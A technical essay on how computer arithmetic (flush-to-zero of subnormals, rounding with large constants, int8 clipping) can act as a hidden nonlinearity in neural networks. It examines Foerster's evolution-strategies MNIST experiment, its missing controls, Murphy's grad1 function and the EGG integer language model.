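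*ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (2017) reports similar behaviour on artificial score landscapes. It compares ES with finite differences, a method that nudges one weight at a time and measures the change in score. High-noise ES crossed a gap in the slope when better scores lay beyond it. Finite differences could also cross the gap with enough momentum (a tendency to keep moving in the same direction), but on a landscape with a cliff, the momentum carried the search further into the region where the score was zero.

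In the MNIST network, some values always lie close to a cutoff, so even small noise makes some of them jump. Suppose all first-layer values in the untrained network rise by the same tiny amount. The 29% outside the flat stretch pass the rise on, which contributes 0.29 to the average slope. A few values cross a cutoff and jump by 1/2, which contributes another 0.48. The total is 0.77, the slope of the best straight-line fit to H. More than 60% of the layer's average response therefore comes from jumps, which the true local derivative leaves out.

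### Estimating a gradient in 669,706 dimensions

Backpropagation finds the derivatives for all 669,706 of the network's parameters (its weights and biases) with roughly the computation of three forward passes, judging by Salimans and colleagues' estimate that evolution strategies save about two-thirds of the computation by skipping backpropagation. A forward pass in evolution strategies returns only a single number, which combines the effects of changing all the parameters at once.

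How much this mixing costs is easy to work out for a smooth score and small σ. Let G be the true gradient over all d parameters. A mirrored pair of copies measures the slope along ε, which is G·ε, and contributes (G·ε)ε to the estimate. The average contribution is G, but its average squared length is (d + 2) times that of G, so a single contribution is almost entirely noise. After m pairs, the correlation between the estimate and the true gradient is about

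√(m/(m + d)).

Measurements in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) fit this formula closely. Zhang, Clune and Stanley trained a conventional ReLU network with 3,274,634 parameters on MNIST. At each step, they computed the true gradient and an ES estimate from 10,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.002. The two had an average correlation of 3.9% over 2,000 steps. Reaching 20% at a fixed set of weights took about 274,000 copies. The formula gives 3.9% and 20.0% for these two cases if the copies came in mirrored pairs.

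Despite the low correlation, the network classified 96.99% of the test images correctly after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.69% for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method based on backpropagation. The correlation between gradients from two random batches of MNIST images was itself only 39%. Zhang and colleagues then ran SGD with enough added random noise to match the correlation of ES, and the two learning curves were almost identical, down to small fluctuations. The noise largely cancels because it points in a new direction at every step, while the small component along the gradient accumulates.

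With the same 10,000 copies in mirrored pairs, the formula gives a correlation of 8.6% for a network of Foerster's size. Reaching 20% would take about 56,000 forward passes per step. These figures are optimistic because a jump adds more noise. In the one-weight example, the estimate from a single noisy copy has a standard deviation of 3.4, so reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 1,200 copies. OpenAI's post doesn't give the noise size or the number of copies that Foerster used.

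In *Non-Differentiable Supervised Learning with Evolution Strategies and Hybrid Methods* (2019), Lenc, Elsen and colleagues tested a related form of ES on a conventional MNIST network with about 500,000 parameters, close to the size of Foerster's. The network reached 97.36% test accuracy with 1,000 copies per step and 99.19% with 20,000, compared with 99.28% for SGD. They judged ES possible but computationally impractical for weights that have usable derivatives, and recommended it for the parts of a model that lack them.

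ES has since become faster. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) build each noise matrix from two thin matrices. For a 512 × 512 layer, the thinnest version needs 1,024 random numbers per copy instead of 262,144. The sum over many copies can still change the weights in every direction. This made training about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES for models with billions of parameters at large population sizes. Foerster is one of the paper's senior authors, and its experiments include a language model that uses integer clipping in place of activation functions.

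### When ES converges to the local gradient

Sarkar and colleagues also proved that if σ shrinks faster than d^(-1/2) as the number of parameters d grows, the exact ES gradient converges to the ordinary local gradient at θ. This seems at first to remove the advantage of ES on discontinuous scores. A noise vector in d dimensions has a length of about σ√d, so under this condition its length shrinks to zero, and nearly all the noisy copies end up so close to θ that the score is approximately linear across them. The error is of order (σ√d)^a, where a is at most 1 and depends on how smoothly the gradient varies.

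With larger noise, where σ is proportional to d^(-1/2), the ES gradient can retain effects of the score's third and higher odd-order derivatives, while the effect of its curvature (the second derivative) cancels by symmetry. If σ shrinks more slowly than that as d grows, the update can grow without limit, even for some smooth cubic scores.

If ES converged to the local gradient in a flushed network, its estimates would no longer reflect jumps or what lies beyond the cutoff. The estimated slope for the weight at 0.4 would be 0, as in the row for σ = 0.02, which would still differ from the slope of 1 that backpropagation gives.

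However, the theorem's assumptions do not fit Foerster's network well. One assumption is that the score is smooth within some fixed distance of θ, no matter how large d becomes, though it may jump farther away. In the untrained MNIST network, the first-layer value closest to a cutoff on an average image is typically about 0.001 away from it. Moving the weight vector by about 0.0001 in the right direction would push that value across the cutoff. Doubling the number of units in the layer halves this typical distance, so the smooth region shrinks as the network grows.

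Another assumption is that the length of the weight vector stays bounded as d grows. With the published initial weights, the length is about 45, and it increases with layer width. Sarkar and colleagues point out that rescaling can fix this, but it would not remove the nearby jumps.

A theorem about a limit also doesn't give a safe value of σ for a particular network. For 669,706 parameters, d^(-1/2) is about 0.0012. Zhang and colleagues used a σ of 0.002, more than three times d^(-1/2) for their network, and ES still behaved like noisy gradient descent on the network's smooth stretches. If Foerster had used the same σ, the noise in a first-layer value would have had a standard deviation of about 0.019 on an average image. About 19 of the 512 first-layer values would have been within that distance of a cutoff at the start of training, so ES would have sampled jumps at every step.

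### Could backpropagation have trained the network?

A straight-through gradient applies a threshold in the forward pass but replaces its slope with a more useful one in the backward pass. Engineers use this method to train quantized networks, whose values can take only a few levels. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the perceptron algorithm of the 1950s. Plain backpropagation on Foerster's network unintentionally uses a straight-through gradient, since the forward pass applies H and the backward pass uses a slope of 1.

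In the one-weight network, let the output be H(w), the loss (H(w) − t)² for a target t, and the step size 0.1. If w starts at 0.4 and the target is 1, the true derivative is 0 and the weight never moves. The straight-through gradient is 2 × (0 − 1) × 1 = −2, so the first step moves w to 0.6, above the cutoff. The assumed slope of 1 is correct there, and w converges to 1.

With a target of 0.3, which H cannot output, the same method never settles. The weight rises from 0.4 to 0.46 and then to 0.52. At 0.52 the output exceeds the target, so the next step lowers the weight to 0.476. The weight keeps crossing the cutoff in both directions.

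Yin and colleagues found a related instability in larger networks. They analysed a network with two layers of weights and a step function between them, and compared several substitutes for the step's slope. They proved that, under their assumptions, training converges with the slope of ReLU or of a ReLU capped at 1. A slope of 1 everywhere, which backpropagation uses on Foerster's network, could make training unstable near certain local minima. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, this choice sometimes drove a network from a good solution to a clearly worse one.

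That warning is valid, but a slope of 1 fits H better than it fits a step function. For large inputs, H is exactly the line y = z, while a step function levels off, which makes a slope of 1 badly wrong there. Across the untrained first layer, the average response to a small perturbation is 0.77, so a slope of 1 is about 30% too large. The correct local derivative averages 0.29, which is much further from 0.77.

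For the same reason, supplying the true derivative of H probably wouldn't fix the problem. A programmer can override a library's rule and set the derivative to 0 inside the flat stretch and 1 outside it. ReLU also has a slope of 0 over half its range and trains well, but it is continuous, so its slopes account for all of its changes, whereas H makes much of its change in jumps. The second- and third-layer biases, which start at zero, would also receive a gradient of exactly zero and never change.

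A more promising option is to keep H in the forward pass and use the slope of a blurred H in the backward pass. At w = 0.4 with σ = 0.1, for example, this could be the slope of 1.37 that ES gives. Each unit would then receive a signal about nearby jumps, with about as much computation as ordinary backpropagation. The blur must not be too narrow, because Suh and colleagues showed that a steep but continuous substitute produces very large slopes very rarely. A batch of samples usually misses them, which makes the estimated gradient wrong even though it looks reliable.

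Ignoring jumps doesn't always ruin training, either. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, retested Suh and colleagues' concern on standard robot-control tasks. A method that combined derivative-based and score-based estimates according to their variance performed well without testing for jumps. This is only indirect evidence about Foerster's network, where jumps make up more of what there is to learn.

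Foerster was therefore right that differentiation libraries ignore flushing, but "impossible" is too strong. Plain backpropagation on the scaled-down network is a crude version of a method that works elsewhere, and a programmer who knows about the threshold can improve it with a better slope. Whether training this way is "difficult" remains an open empirical question, because the post doesn't say whether its backpropagation run used the scaled-down network. ES has the practical advantage that it can exploit a threshold nobody has written into a derivative rule, provided that its noise is large enough to cross it.

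## What the MNIST experiment shows and leaves untested

Foerster's evidence that ES exploited flushing comes from two training runs. In one, the three-layer linear network was trained on MNIST with backpropagation and correctly classified 94% of the training images and 92% of the test images. In the other, the same network was trained with ES, with its hidden values scaled down to about 10^-38, and correctly classified more than 99% of the training images and 96.7% of the test images. Foerster attributes the improvement to flushing. The training accuracy makes that very likely, but the runs differed in more than one respect, and Foerster reports no experiment that separates the differences.

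### The accuracy figures

MNIST contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe it in *The MNIST Database* as a subset of a larger collection from NIST, the US standards institute, with every digit scaled to a common size and centred. A program learns only from the training images, so its accuracy on the test images measures how well it classifies new handwriting.

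Counts of errors make the results easier to compare:

| Classifier | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Errors on 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer linear classifier, 1998 | not given | 88.0% | 1,200 |
| Logistic regression | not given | 91.95% | 805 |
| Linear network, backpropagation | 94% | 92% | about 800 |
| Linear network, ES, scaled down | above 99% | 96.7% | about 330 |
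| ReLU network with the same layer widths | not given | 98.40% | 160 |

The first two rows are linear classifiers without hidden layers. LeCun's *MNIST handwritten digit database* lists the 1998 classifier with an error rate of 12.0% on unprocessed images. Logistic regression computes one weighted sum per digit and adjusts the weights to make the correct digit as probable as possible. Its figure comes from a university notebook, *logistic regression digits*. Foerster's backpropagation run did no better, as expected, because the extra layers add about 660,000 parameters but collapse into a single linear layer, so the network can't compute any new functions.

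The last row comes from *mnist_mlp.md*, an example program for the machine-learning library Keras. Its network has the same layer widths as Foerster's, with a ReLU after each hidden layer, and trains for 20 passes through the data. It also uses dropout, which switches off a random fifth of the hidden units at each training step to improve results on new images. Foerster's ES run removed about 470 of the 640 errors separating the linear network from this one, or 73%.

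Chance in the choice of test images cannot explain the 4.7-point accuracy gap between Foerster's two runs. With 10,000 images, the standard error is about 0.27 percentage points at 92% accuracy and 0.18 at 96.7%, so the gap is about 14 times the combined standard error.

### What the post leaves out

Foerster published the network and its initial weights but not the program that trained it. The post doesn't give the number of noisy copies per step, the noise size, the step size or the number of steps. It also omits the training objective, the random seeds, the hardware, the number of runs and the variation between them.

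Zhang and colleagues reported most of these details for their ES experiments on MNIST three months later. They gave the number of copies and the noise size, trained on batches of 50 images, and averaged the accuracy over five runs. They applied the estimated gradient with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, at a learning rate of 0.001. They scored each copy by its negative cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss, and it shrinks as the network gives the correct digit a higher probability.

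Some of Foerster's omissions probably matter little. The standard errors above reflect chance in the choice of test images but not randomness in training. If Foerster ran ES several times and reported the best run, or tested the network throughout training and reported the highest accuracy, a typical result would be somewhat lower, but neither practice would plausibly explain a gap of 470 images.

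The hardware matters more for repeating the experiment, because the same code would probably not produce the effect on a CPU.

It is also unclear how many training images the 99% covers, because the published code takes images in batches and Foerster doesn't give the batch size or say whether ES used all 60,000 images. An affine map has 785 adjustable numbers for each digit, enough to fit almost any few hundred images perfectly, whatever their labels. Accuracy above 99% on a set that small would therefore not be evidence of nonlinearity. The test accuracy of 96.7% makes this explanation unlikely, however, because a linear map fitted to a few hundred images would do badly on new ones.

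### Was ES simply better at training a linear network?

Foerster changed the training method between the two runs and apparently also the scale of the hidden activations, since the post mentions small activations only in connection with ES. Either change could have raised the accuracy.

Existing evidence suggests that ES did not find a better linear map than backpropagation did. On Zhang and colleagues' conventional network, ES did worse than SGD and behaved like SGD with added noise. A linear network also leaves little room for a better optimizer to help, because its cross-entropy loss is convex in the merged weights and biases. Every local minimum over those merged values is therefore a global minimum. Logistic regression searches over these values directly and reaches the same test accuracy as Foerster's backpropagation run.

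In *Deep linear networks are okay*, a discussion on a forum run by the research company Numenta, one participant trained networks with two, four, six and eight layers of 784 units on MNIST. The linear networks levelled off at a much higher error than networks with ordinary activation functions, and their final performance did not seem to depend on depth.

The training objective is a more serious rival explanation. Accuracy depends only on how many answers are correct, so a tiny change to the weights usually leaves it unchanged, and its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Backpropagation therefore needs a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy. ES can maximize accuracy directly because it averages over noise added to the weights, which smooths the objective. Foerster may have used ES to maximize accuracy in this way.

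The two objectives can lead to very different linear classifiers. Suppose ten points of class A lie at 0 on a line, ten points of class B lie at 1, and one stray point of class B lies at −20. A cutoff at 0.5 classifies 20 of the 21 points correctly. Logistic regression gives class B a probability of 0.52 at 0, 0.51 at 1 and 0.75 at −20, so it assigns every point to B and makes ten errors. The stray point dominates the fit because the loss keeps growing with distance on the wrong side of the boundary, whereas each error lowers accuracy by the same amount.

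MNIST's limited range of pixel values rules out outliers this extreme. Still, the two single-layer classifiers in the table differ by almost 400 test errors, although both are linear. A gain of 470 test errors therefore does not by itself show that a network has become nonlinear.

### Why 99% on the training images is strong evidence

On the full training set, the backpropagation network's 94% accuracy means about 3,600 errors, and the ES network's accuracy of more than 99% means fewer than 600. If the ES network was linear, it was an affine map that made less than about one-sixth as many errors as the backpropagation network.

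*On Linear Separability of the MNIST Handwritten Digits Dataset* (Hajnal, 2026) tests whether affine functions can perfectly separate pairs of digits. For each pair, Hajnal looked for weights w and a constant b that make w·x + b at least 1 for every image of one digit and at most −1 for every image of the other. This is a linear program, so a solver can either find a solution or prove that none exists. In the training set, 38 of the 45 pairs were separable. The seven inseparable pairs were 2–3, 2–8, 3–5, 3–8, 4–9, 5–8 and 7–9.

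No affine function separates the 4s from the 9s in the training set, so no affine map can classify all the training images correctly. If one did, its score for 4 minus its score for 9 would be an affine function that separated the two digits. Hajnal also found that no digit is separable from the other nine taken together, but that result alone doesn't rule out a perfect affine classifier, because a classifier that picks the highest of ten scores needs only the pairwise separations.

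The pairwise results don't rule out an affine map with 99% training accuracy, because a single oddly written digit can make a pair inseparable. An affine map must misclassify at least one image from each inseparable pair, but one misclassified 3, one 8 and one 9 would be enough to cover all seven pairs. The results therefore prove only that the map makes at least three errors, so its training accuracy is at most 99.995%.

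The argument against an affine map with between 3 and 600 errors is less formal. The map's decision boundaries would have to pass very precisely between similar-looking 4s and 9s, or 3s and 5s. ES is poorly suited to finding such boundaries, because it maximizes the average score of noisy copies, and noise in the weights would put many of these images on the wrong side. The map would also have to classify 96.7% of new images correctly, while the linear classifiers in the table reach only about 92%. Such a map may exist, but it is a much less likely explanation than a network whose arithmetic was nonlinear from the first training step.

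Training accuracy is better evidence than test accuracy here, partly because the training set is larger. Hajnal found that all 45 pairs of digits are separable in the 10,000 test images and attributes this to the smaller sample.

### Experiments that would identify the cause

Three experiments would show whether flushing produced the gain:

| Experiment | Result if flushing was responsible | Result that would count against it |
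|---|---|---|
| Repeat the ES run at ordinary scale (s = 1) | training accuracy near 94% | above 99%, so ES or its objective is enough |
| Rerun the trained weights as an affine map | a clear fall in accuracy | still above 99%, so the trained network was effectively linear |
| Rerun the trained weights at ordinary scale with H written into the program | almost the same predictions as before | different predictions, so H is not the whole explanation |

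The first experiment is the most important because it holds the optimizer fixed. It must use the same objective, noise size and number of steps as the original run. An intermediate result, such as 96%, would mean the objective and the nonlinearity had both contributed.

There are three ways to run the trained weights as an affine map, and they should agree apart from rounding. The simplest is to remove the scaling. The second is to multiply the three matrices together beforehand, which goes further because it leaves only one layer where anything nonlinear could happen. The third is to keep the scaling and turn subnormals on. This leaves the program unchanged, so any fall in accuracy would point directly to flushing.

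The third version is convenient to run on a CPU, where PyTorch's *torch.set_flush_denormal* turns flushing on or off. The function has no effect on GPUs. Both of the processor's switches, FTZ and DAZ, must be off.

Before any of these reruns, the experimenter should set every second- and third-layer bias smaller than 1/2 to zero. These biases have no effect in the scaled network, so random updates can make them drift during training. Once flushing stops, they would enter the sums and could lower the accuracy by themselves.

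The size of the fall would not measure how much flushing had helped, because ES chose the weights for a network with thresholds. Without the thresholds, those weights might perform far worse than a network that was linear throughout training. The small XOR network is an extreme case, since it outputs only zeros without flushing. A better baseline is a well-trained linear network, which Foerster's backpropagation run provides.

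The third experiment could use PyTorch's *Hardshrink*, which is nearly identical to H. By default, it sets values between −1/2 and 1/2 to zero and leaves values outside that range unchanged. It differs from H only at −1/2 and 1/2, which Hardshrink also sets to zero. The program would have to apply it everywhere that flushing occurred in the original, including to the later biases.

### Was ES necessary?

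Even if all three experiments confirmed that flushing caused the gain, backpropagation might have achieved the same gain. Foerster doubts that it could, and two more runs would test this.

The first untested case is training the scaled network with plain backpropagation, which would amount to using a straight-through gradient. If that reached about 97% accuracy on the test set, flushing would still explain the gain, but ES would have been unnecessary. If accuracy stayed near 92%, the result would support Foerster's doubts, at least for the settings used in the run.

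Backpropagation could plausibly exceed 92%. H acts strongly even in the untrained network, so the last layer receives nonlinear features of the image from the start. Backpropagation could improve the weights on those features even if its gradients for the earlier layers were poor.

The second run uses backpropagation, with H written out at ordinary scale and its true derivative supplied. High accuracy would show that H works as an activation function in conventional training, but low accuracy would be harder to interpret. H might be a poor activation function, or it might be useful but difficult to train with a derivative that leaves out the jumps. Training the same written-out network with ES would help distinguish these possibilities. The result should also match ES on the scaled network, since the two networks compute almost the same function.

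Compute is not an obstacle. With Zhang and colleagues' settings, one ES run evaluates 10,000 copies on 50 images at each of 2,000 steps, or a billion single-image forward passes in total. Each pass through Foerster's network takes about 1.3 million additions and multiplications, so the run needs roughly 10^15 operations, plus those for generating the noise. The forward passes are a small job for one modern GPU.

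### Replications and later discussion

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the MNIST result, the complete training code or any of the controls above. Later authors mostly cite the post as a source of ideas. Sarkar and colleagues say it inspired them to remove the activation functions from their language model. That model relies on integer clipping, however, so its success does not test the claim about float32 underflow. The blog post *Non-linearities in floating point arithmetic* (2025) recommends Foerster's work as further reading, alongside Tom Murphy VII's experiments with rounding.

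In the Numenta forum discussion, the participant who linked to Foerster's post was surprised that "such a slight thing could have an effect" and wondered whether very small nonlinearities might be the way forward. Another asked why anyone would not use a nonlinear function in the first place.

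## Rounding and integer clipping as activation functions

Flushing small numbers to zero is one of several ways computer arithmetic can supply a nonlinearity. Ordinary rounding can also supply one, using numbers of any convenient size, whether or not the machine flushes subnormals. So can clipping values to the narrow range of an 8-bit integer.

### Rounding with a large constant

Float32 numbers between 2^23 (8,388,608) and 2^24 are exactly 1 apart. The constant C = 12,582,912, which is 1.5 × 2^23, lies in the middle of that interval. When a program adds C to a small number x, the hardware has to return an integer, and subtracting C again causes no further error. Let

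R(x) = (x + C) − C.

In exact arithmetic R(x) equals x, but in float32 it equals x rounded to the nearest integer, for any x up to about four million in magnitude. For example, 0.3 + C rounds to C, so R(0.3) is 0, while 0.6 + C rounds to C + 1, so R(0.6) is 1. Ties go to the even neighbour, so R(0.5) is 0 and R(1.5) is 2.

The factor of 1.5 allows negative inputs to be rounded to integers too. With a constant of 2^23, a negative x would push the sum below 2^23, where float32 numbers are 1/2 apart, and −0.4 would round to −0.5 instead of 0. Smaller constants give finer steps. For example, 1.5 × 2^20 rounds to multiples of 1/8.

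One rounded unit is enough for XOR. Let the output be

x1 + x2 − 2·R(0.3·x1 + 0.3·x2).

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | 0.3·x1 + 0.3·x2 | R | Output | Output in exact arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

Any weight above 1/4 and up to 1/2 would work in place of 0.3, because the weighted sum must round to 0 when one input is active and to 1 when two are.

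Written as a linear network, this takes three layers. The first computes x1 + x2 in one unit and 0.3·x1 + 0.3·x2 + C in the other, with C as a bias. The second layer has a bias of −C on the second unit, and the third combines the two units. Exact algebra permits merging the last two layers, but in float32 the merged network would output 0 for all four inputs. For the input (0, 1), the merged layer would have to store 1 − 2C = −25,165,823, but float32 can represent only even numbers at that size. This would round to −2C, and adding 2C back would give 0.

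This version of XOR does not depend on the subnormal settings that determined whether Foerster's network worked, but it can fail in other ways. If compiler options allow algebraic simplification of floating-point code, the compiler may replace (x + C) − C with x. Using float64 would also remove the effect, because its numbers near C are only about 2 × 10^-9 apart.

R is a step function, so its true slope is 0 everywhere except at the jumps. As with H, plain backpropagation amounts to a straight-through gradient, and evolution strategies need noise large enough to reach the next jump.

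### Repeated multiplication in half precision

Tom Murphy VII, who also publishes as Tom 7, trained networks whose only nonlinearity was rounding. His paper *GradIEEEnt half decent* appeared in the Association for Computational Heresy's *A Record of the Proceedings of SIGBOVIK 2023*. SIGBOVIK is a humorous conference, but the experiments are real and Murphy published the source code.

Murphy allowed himself only to add constants or variables and to multiply by constants. He chose the 16-bit half-precision format, FP16, because its 11 significant bits make rounding errors large. His first function, x + 128 − 128, rounds positive inputs to multiples of 1/8 and negative ones to multiples of 1/16. He expected it to train badly because its slope is zero almost everywhere.

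The function he settled on, grad1, multiplies its input by 1 − 1/2048 five hundred times and then once by 1.3232421875. In exact arithmetic this is the straight line y = 1.0365x. In half precision, its shape depends on the spacing between representable numbers.

In exact arithmetic, multiplying x by 1 − 1/2048 subtracts x/2048. Between 1/2 and 1, half-precision numbers are 1/2048 apart, so x/2048 is more than half a gap and less than a whole one. The hardware rounds the result to the next number down, so every multiplication subtracts exactly 1/2048, whatever x is. Between 1/4 and 1/2 the gaps are half as wide, and each multiplication subtracts 1/4096. After 500 multiplications, an input of 1 has become 1 − 500/2048 = 0.7559, where exact arithmetic gives 0.7833. The final factor scales 0.7559 back to 1.

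An input that stays above 1/2 through all 500 steps loses a fixed amount, so the output rises one for one with the input. An input that starts above 1/2 and ends below it behaves differently. A slightly larger input spends more steps in the upper interval, where each step costs twice as much, and half of its advantage disappears. After the final scaling, the slope of grad1 therefore alternates between 1.32 and 0.66:

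| x | grad1(x) | Exact arithmetic | Slope of grad1 up to the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.259 | 0.66 |
| 0.372 | 0.331 | 0.386 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.518 | 0.66 |
| 0.744 | 0.662 | 0.771 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.037 | |

The pattern repeats each time the input halves, until the numbers become subnormal, and negative inputs mirror positive ones. The function is not additive, because grad1(0.25) + grad1(0.5) is 0.75, but grad1(0.75) is 0.67.

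### Training with a tabulated derivative

Murphy trained with backpropagation rather than evolution strategies, which requires a derivative. No library would have given him a useful one for grad1's 501 multiplications, so he measured it. Half precision has only 65,536 bit patterns, which let him store grad1's output for every possible input in one table and its derivative in another. He smoothed the derivative before storing it so that it would follow the function's two slopes rather than the tiny steps between neighbouring numbers.

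The forward pass rounded to half precision after every operation. The rest of training used float32 because an earlier attempt to do everything in half precision worked badly. The finished network needs only half-precision additions and multiplications by constants.

Foerster doubted that backpropagation could exploit such effects, but ordinary training worked once Murphy supplied the derivative. However, grad1 is an easier case than H because it has no jumps when viewed at a coarse scale.

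### Scores against ordinary activation functions

Murphy tested seven activation functions on three tasks. Two were classifying images, from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the third was predicting how Stockfish, a strong chess program, would evaluate a position. Within each task, every network had the same structure and initial weights, and the output layer had no activation function. The image networks had two convolutional layers, two sparsely connected layers of 1,024 units and a fully connected output layer.

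The table gives six of the seven functions. The chess score is the share of about 100,000 new positions in which the network and Stockfish favoured the same side.

| Function | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU (slope 0.1 below zero) | 99.39% | 73.11% | 78.17% |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 98.93% | 67.82% | 78.53% |
| Logistic | 98.20% | 56.83% | 72.05% |
| grad1 | 97.29% | 53.56% | 78.92% |
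| x + 64 − 64 | 82.66% | 43.60% | 75.41% |
| None | 81.96% | 41.07% | 75.98% |
| grad1, merged into one linear layer | 39.19% | 30.58% | 58.19% |

The networks with grad1 beat those without an activation function on all three tasks. The gain on MNIST may be inflated, because the 82% scored without an activation function is poor even for a linear classifier. Logistic regression reaches about 92%. Murphy shifted the training images at random and added noise, which makes the task harder for a linear model, and he describes his own training software as much worse than the standard packages. Even so, grad1's 97.29% is more than five percentage points above logistic regression, and no linear classifier discussed so far comes close to it.

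The last row shows a control that Foerster's experiment did not include. Murphy took the trained grad1 networks and computed the single linear layer that each would equal in exact arithmetic. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 97.29% to 39.19%, so the trained networks depended on rounding. The network trained without an activation function is the fairer baseline for measuring how much rounding helped.

On chess, grad1 had the highest score. It beat the hyperbolic tangent by only 0.4 percentage points, and with one result per function, we can't tell how much of that lead comes from luck in training. Murphy also had the networks play by choosing the legal move that led to the best predicted position. The grad1 player, with an added rule to recognize checkmate and stalemate, was slightly stronger than a version of Stockfish that plays half its moves at random.

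The gap between grad1 and x + 64 − 64 is harder to explain, since both are nearly linear. For inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the best-fitting line leaves about 0.12% of the variance unexplained for grad1 and about 0.06% for x + 64 − 64, compared with 23% for H in Foerster's first layer and 27% for ReLU. So a very small departure from linearity can be enough, presumably because later layers can cancel the linear part and amplify what remains.

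The most likely reason for the gap is the gradient. For x + 64 − 64, Murphy used a straight-through gradient, with a slope of 1 everywhere, and the network did little better than a linear one on images and slightly worse on chess. Nobody has reported training Foerster's scaled-down network with plain backpropagation, and Murphy's is the closest published experiment. It is weak evidence about how that training would go, because the steps of x + 64 − 64 are at most 1/16 high, while the jumps of H are 1/2.

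Murphy also used rounding to compute exact logical operations. To find whether two bits a and b are both 1, his code computes 0.4985·(a + b) + 1741 − 1741. Half-precision numbers near 1741 are 1 apart, so the result is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. His XOR is a + b minus twice this result, the same construction as the float32 example above with a different weight and constant. He used such operations to build 8-bit arithmetic and an emulator for the processor of the Nintendo Entertainment System, which ran the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* at about one frame every nine seconds. Ordinary code handled memory access and interrupts.

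### Clipping in an 8-bit language model

The most ambitious follow-up to the 2017 experiment is EGG, a language model that Sarkar and colleagues trained without activation functions. They first described it in November 2025 and presented it at ICML in 2026. Their paper calls the 2017 mechanism rounding error, but it was flushing to zero.

EGG stores every weight as an int8, a whole number from −127 to 127. (The format also allows −128, which the authors exclude for symmetry.) A layer works in three steps:

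1. It multiplies 8-bit inputs by 8-bit weights and adds the products in a 32-bit integer.
2. It divides the sum by 16√n, where n is the number of inputs. For 256 inputs the divisor is 256, so the hardware only has to shift the bits eight places to the right.
3. It converts the result back to int8 and replaces anything outside the range with the nearest limit.

For example, a sum of 20,000 becomes 78, and a sum of 50,000, which would become 195, is clipped to 127. Apart from the fractions dropped in the second step, the arithmetic is exact until the third step. EGG's longest sums have 1,024 terms of at most 127 × 127 each, so they reach at most 16.5 million, and a 32-bit integer can hold more than two billion. Unlike floating-point addition, integer addition also gives the same answer in any order.

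Clipping is almost the reverse of H. In this sketch, double lines mark the flat stretches:

```
        H(z)                           clip(z)
          |   /                           |
          |  /                            |  ====== 127
          | /                             | /
          |                               |/
--------=====-------- z       ------------+------------ z
          |                              /|
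        / |                             / |
       /  |                   -127 =====  |
      /   |                               |
```

Clipping leaves small values unchanged and limits large ones. Unlike H, it has no jumps other than the steps of 1 between neighbouring integers. It has the same shape as the "hard" hyperbolic tangent, an activation function that programmers sometimes write out explicitly.

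Clipping can also compute XOR. Let 127 stand for an active input and 0 for an inactive one, with the division omitted. Then clip(x1 + x2) is 127 when at least one input is active, and 2·clip(x1 + x2) − x1 − x2 gives 0, 127, 127 and 0 for the input pairs (0, 0), (0, 127), (127, 0) and (127, 127). Without clipping, the same weights compute x1 + x2.

The three effects place different demands on a program:

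| Effect | Where it is flat | What the program must arrange | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flush to zero | near zero | values around 10^-38 in float32 | keeping subnormals |
| Rounding | between jumps | a large constant, or many multiplications | a more precise format, or algebraic simplification |
| Integer clipping | beyond the limits | values that reach the limits | a wider integer format |

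### The design of EGG

EGG is a recurrent network that predicts text one byte at a time. After each byte, it updates a list of stored values, called its state, which it uses when it reads the next byte. The version that Sarkar and colleagues trained has six layers and a width of 256, which gives 4.86 million parameters by their formula.

Each layer contains two blocks. The first is a variant of the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which mixes old state and new information in proportions that depend on the input. The second multiplies the 256 values by a matrix to produce 1,024 values, then multiplies those by another matrix to return to 256. EGG normalizes the values before each block, adds the block's output to the unnormalized values, and clips the sum.

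A standard GRU applies a logistic function to its gate, which decides how much of the state to replace, and a hyperbolic tangent to the proposed new values. EGG omits both. With s for the old state, p for the proposed state and f for the gate's 8-bit value, the new state is

s + (f + 127)·(p − s)/256.

Because f lies between −127 and 127, the fraction (f + 127)/256 lies between 0 and just over 0.99. Clipping thus keeps the gate between 0 and 1, as the logistic function normally would.

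Training also uses integers. The evolution strategy adds noise of about one integer step to each weight and compares pairs of copies with opposite noise. Each pair contributes only the direction that scored better, or nothing if the two tie. The program adds up these contributions for each weight and moves the weight by 1 if the total passes a threshold. The threshold rises during training, so roughly 40% of the weights move at step 100 and 6% at step 1,000.

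### How much of EGG's nonlinearity is clipping?

EGG has no activation functions, but two of its operations would be nonlinear even with unlimited precision and range, so its arithmetic is not its only source of nonlinearity.

Normalization and the gate are both nonlinear. Normalization multiplies each value by a trained weight and divides by the average absolute value of the whole list. If every input doubles, the average doubles too and the output stays the same, so normalization fails the scaling test. In the gate, the formula for the new state multiplies f by p − s. Both depend on the current input, so their product is quadratic.

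An affine map could not have achieved EGG's score, though one could in principle have achieved Foerster's. EGG's score still doesn't prove that clipping was responsible. The cleanest place to look for clipping's effect is the second block, where the cast to int8 is the only operation between the two matrices.

At the start of training, that cast clips almost nothing. Sarkar and colleagues draw the initial weights with a standard deviation of 16 and choose the divisor 16√n to keep values at a steady size. If the normalized values roughly follow a normal distribution, they and the results of the first matrix both start with a standard deviation of about 20. The limit of 127 is more than six standard deviations away, so only about one value in four billion reaches it. The two matrices therefore initially act as a single linear layer, apart from the rounding in the division. By comparison, flushing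 sets about seven in ten first-layer values to zero in the untrained MNIST network.

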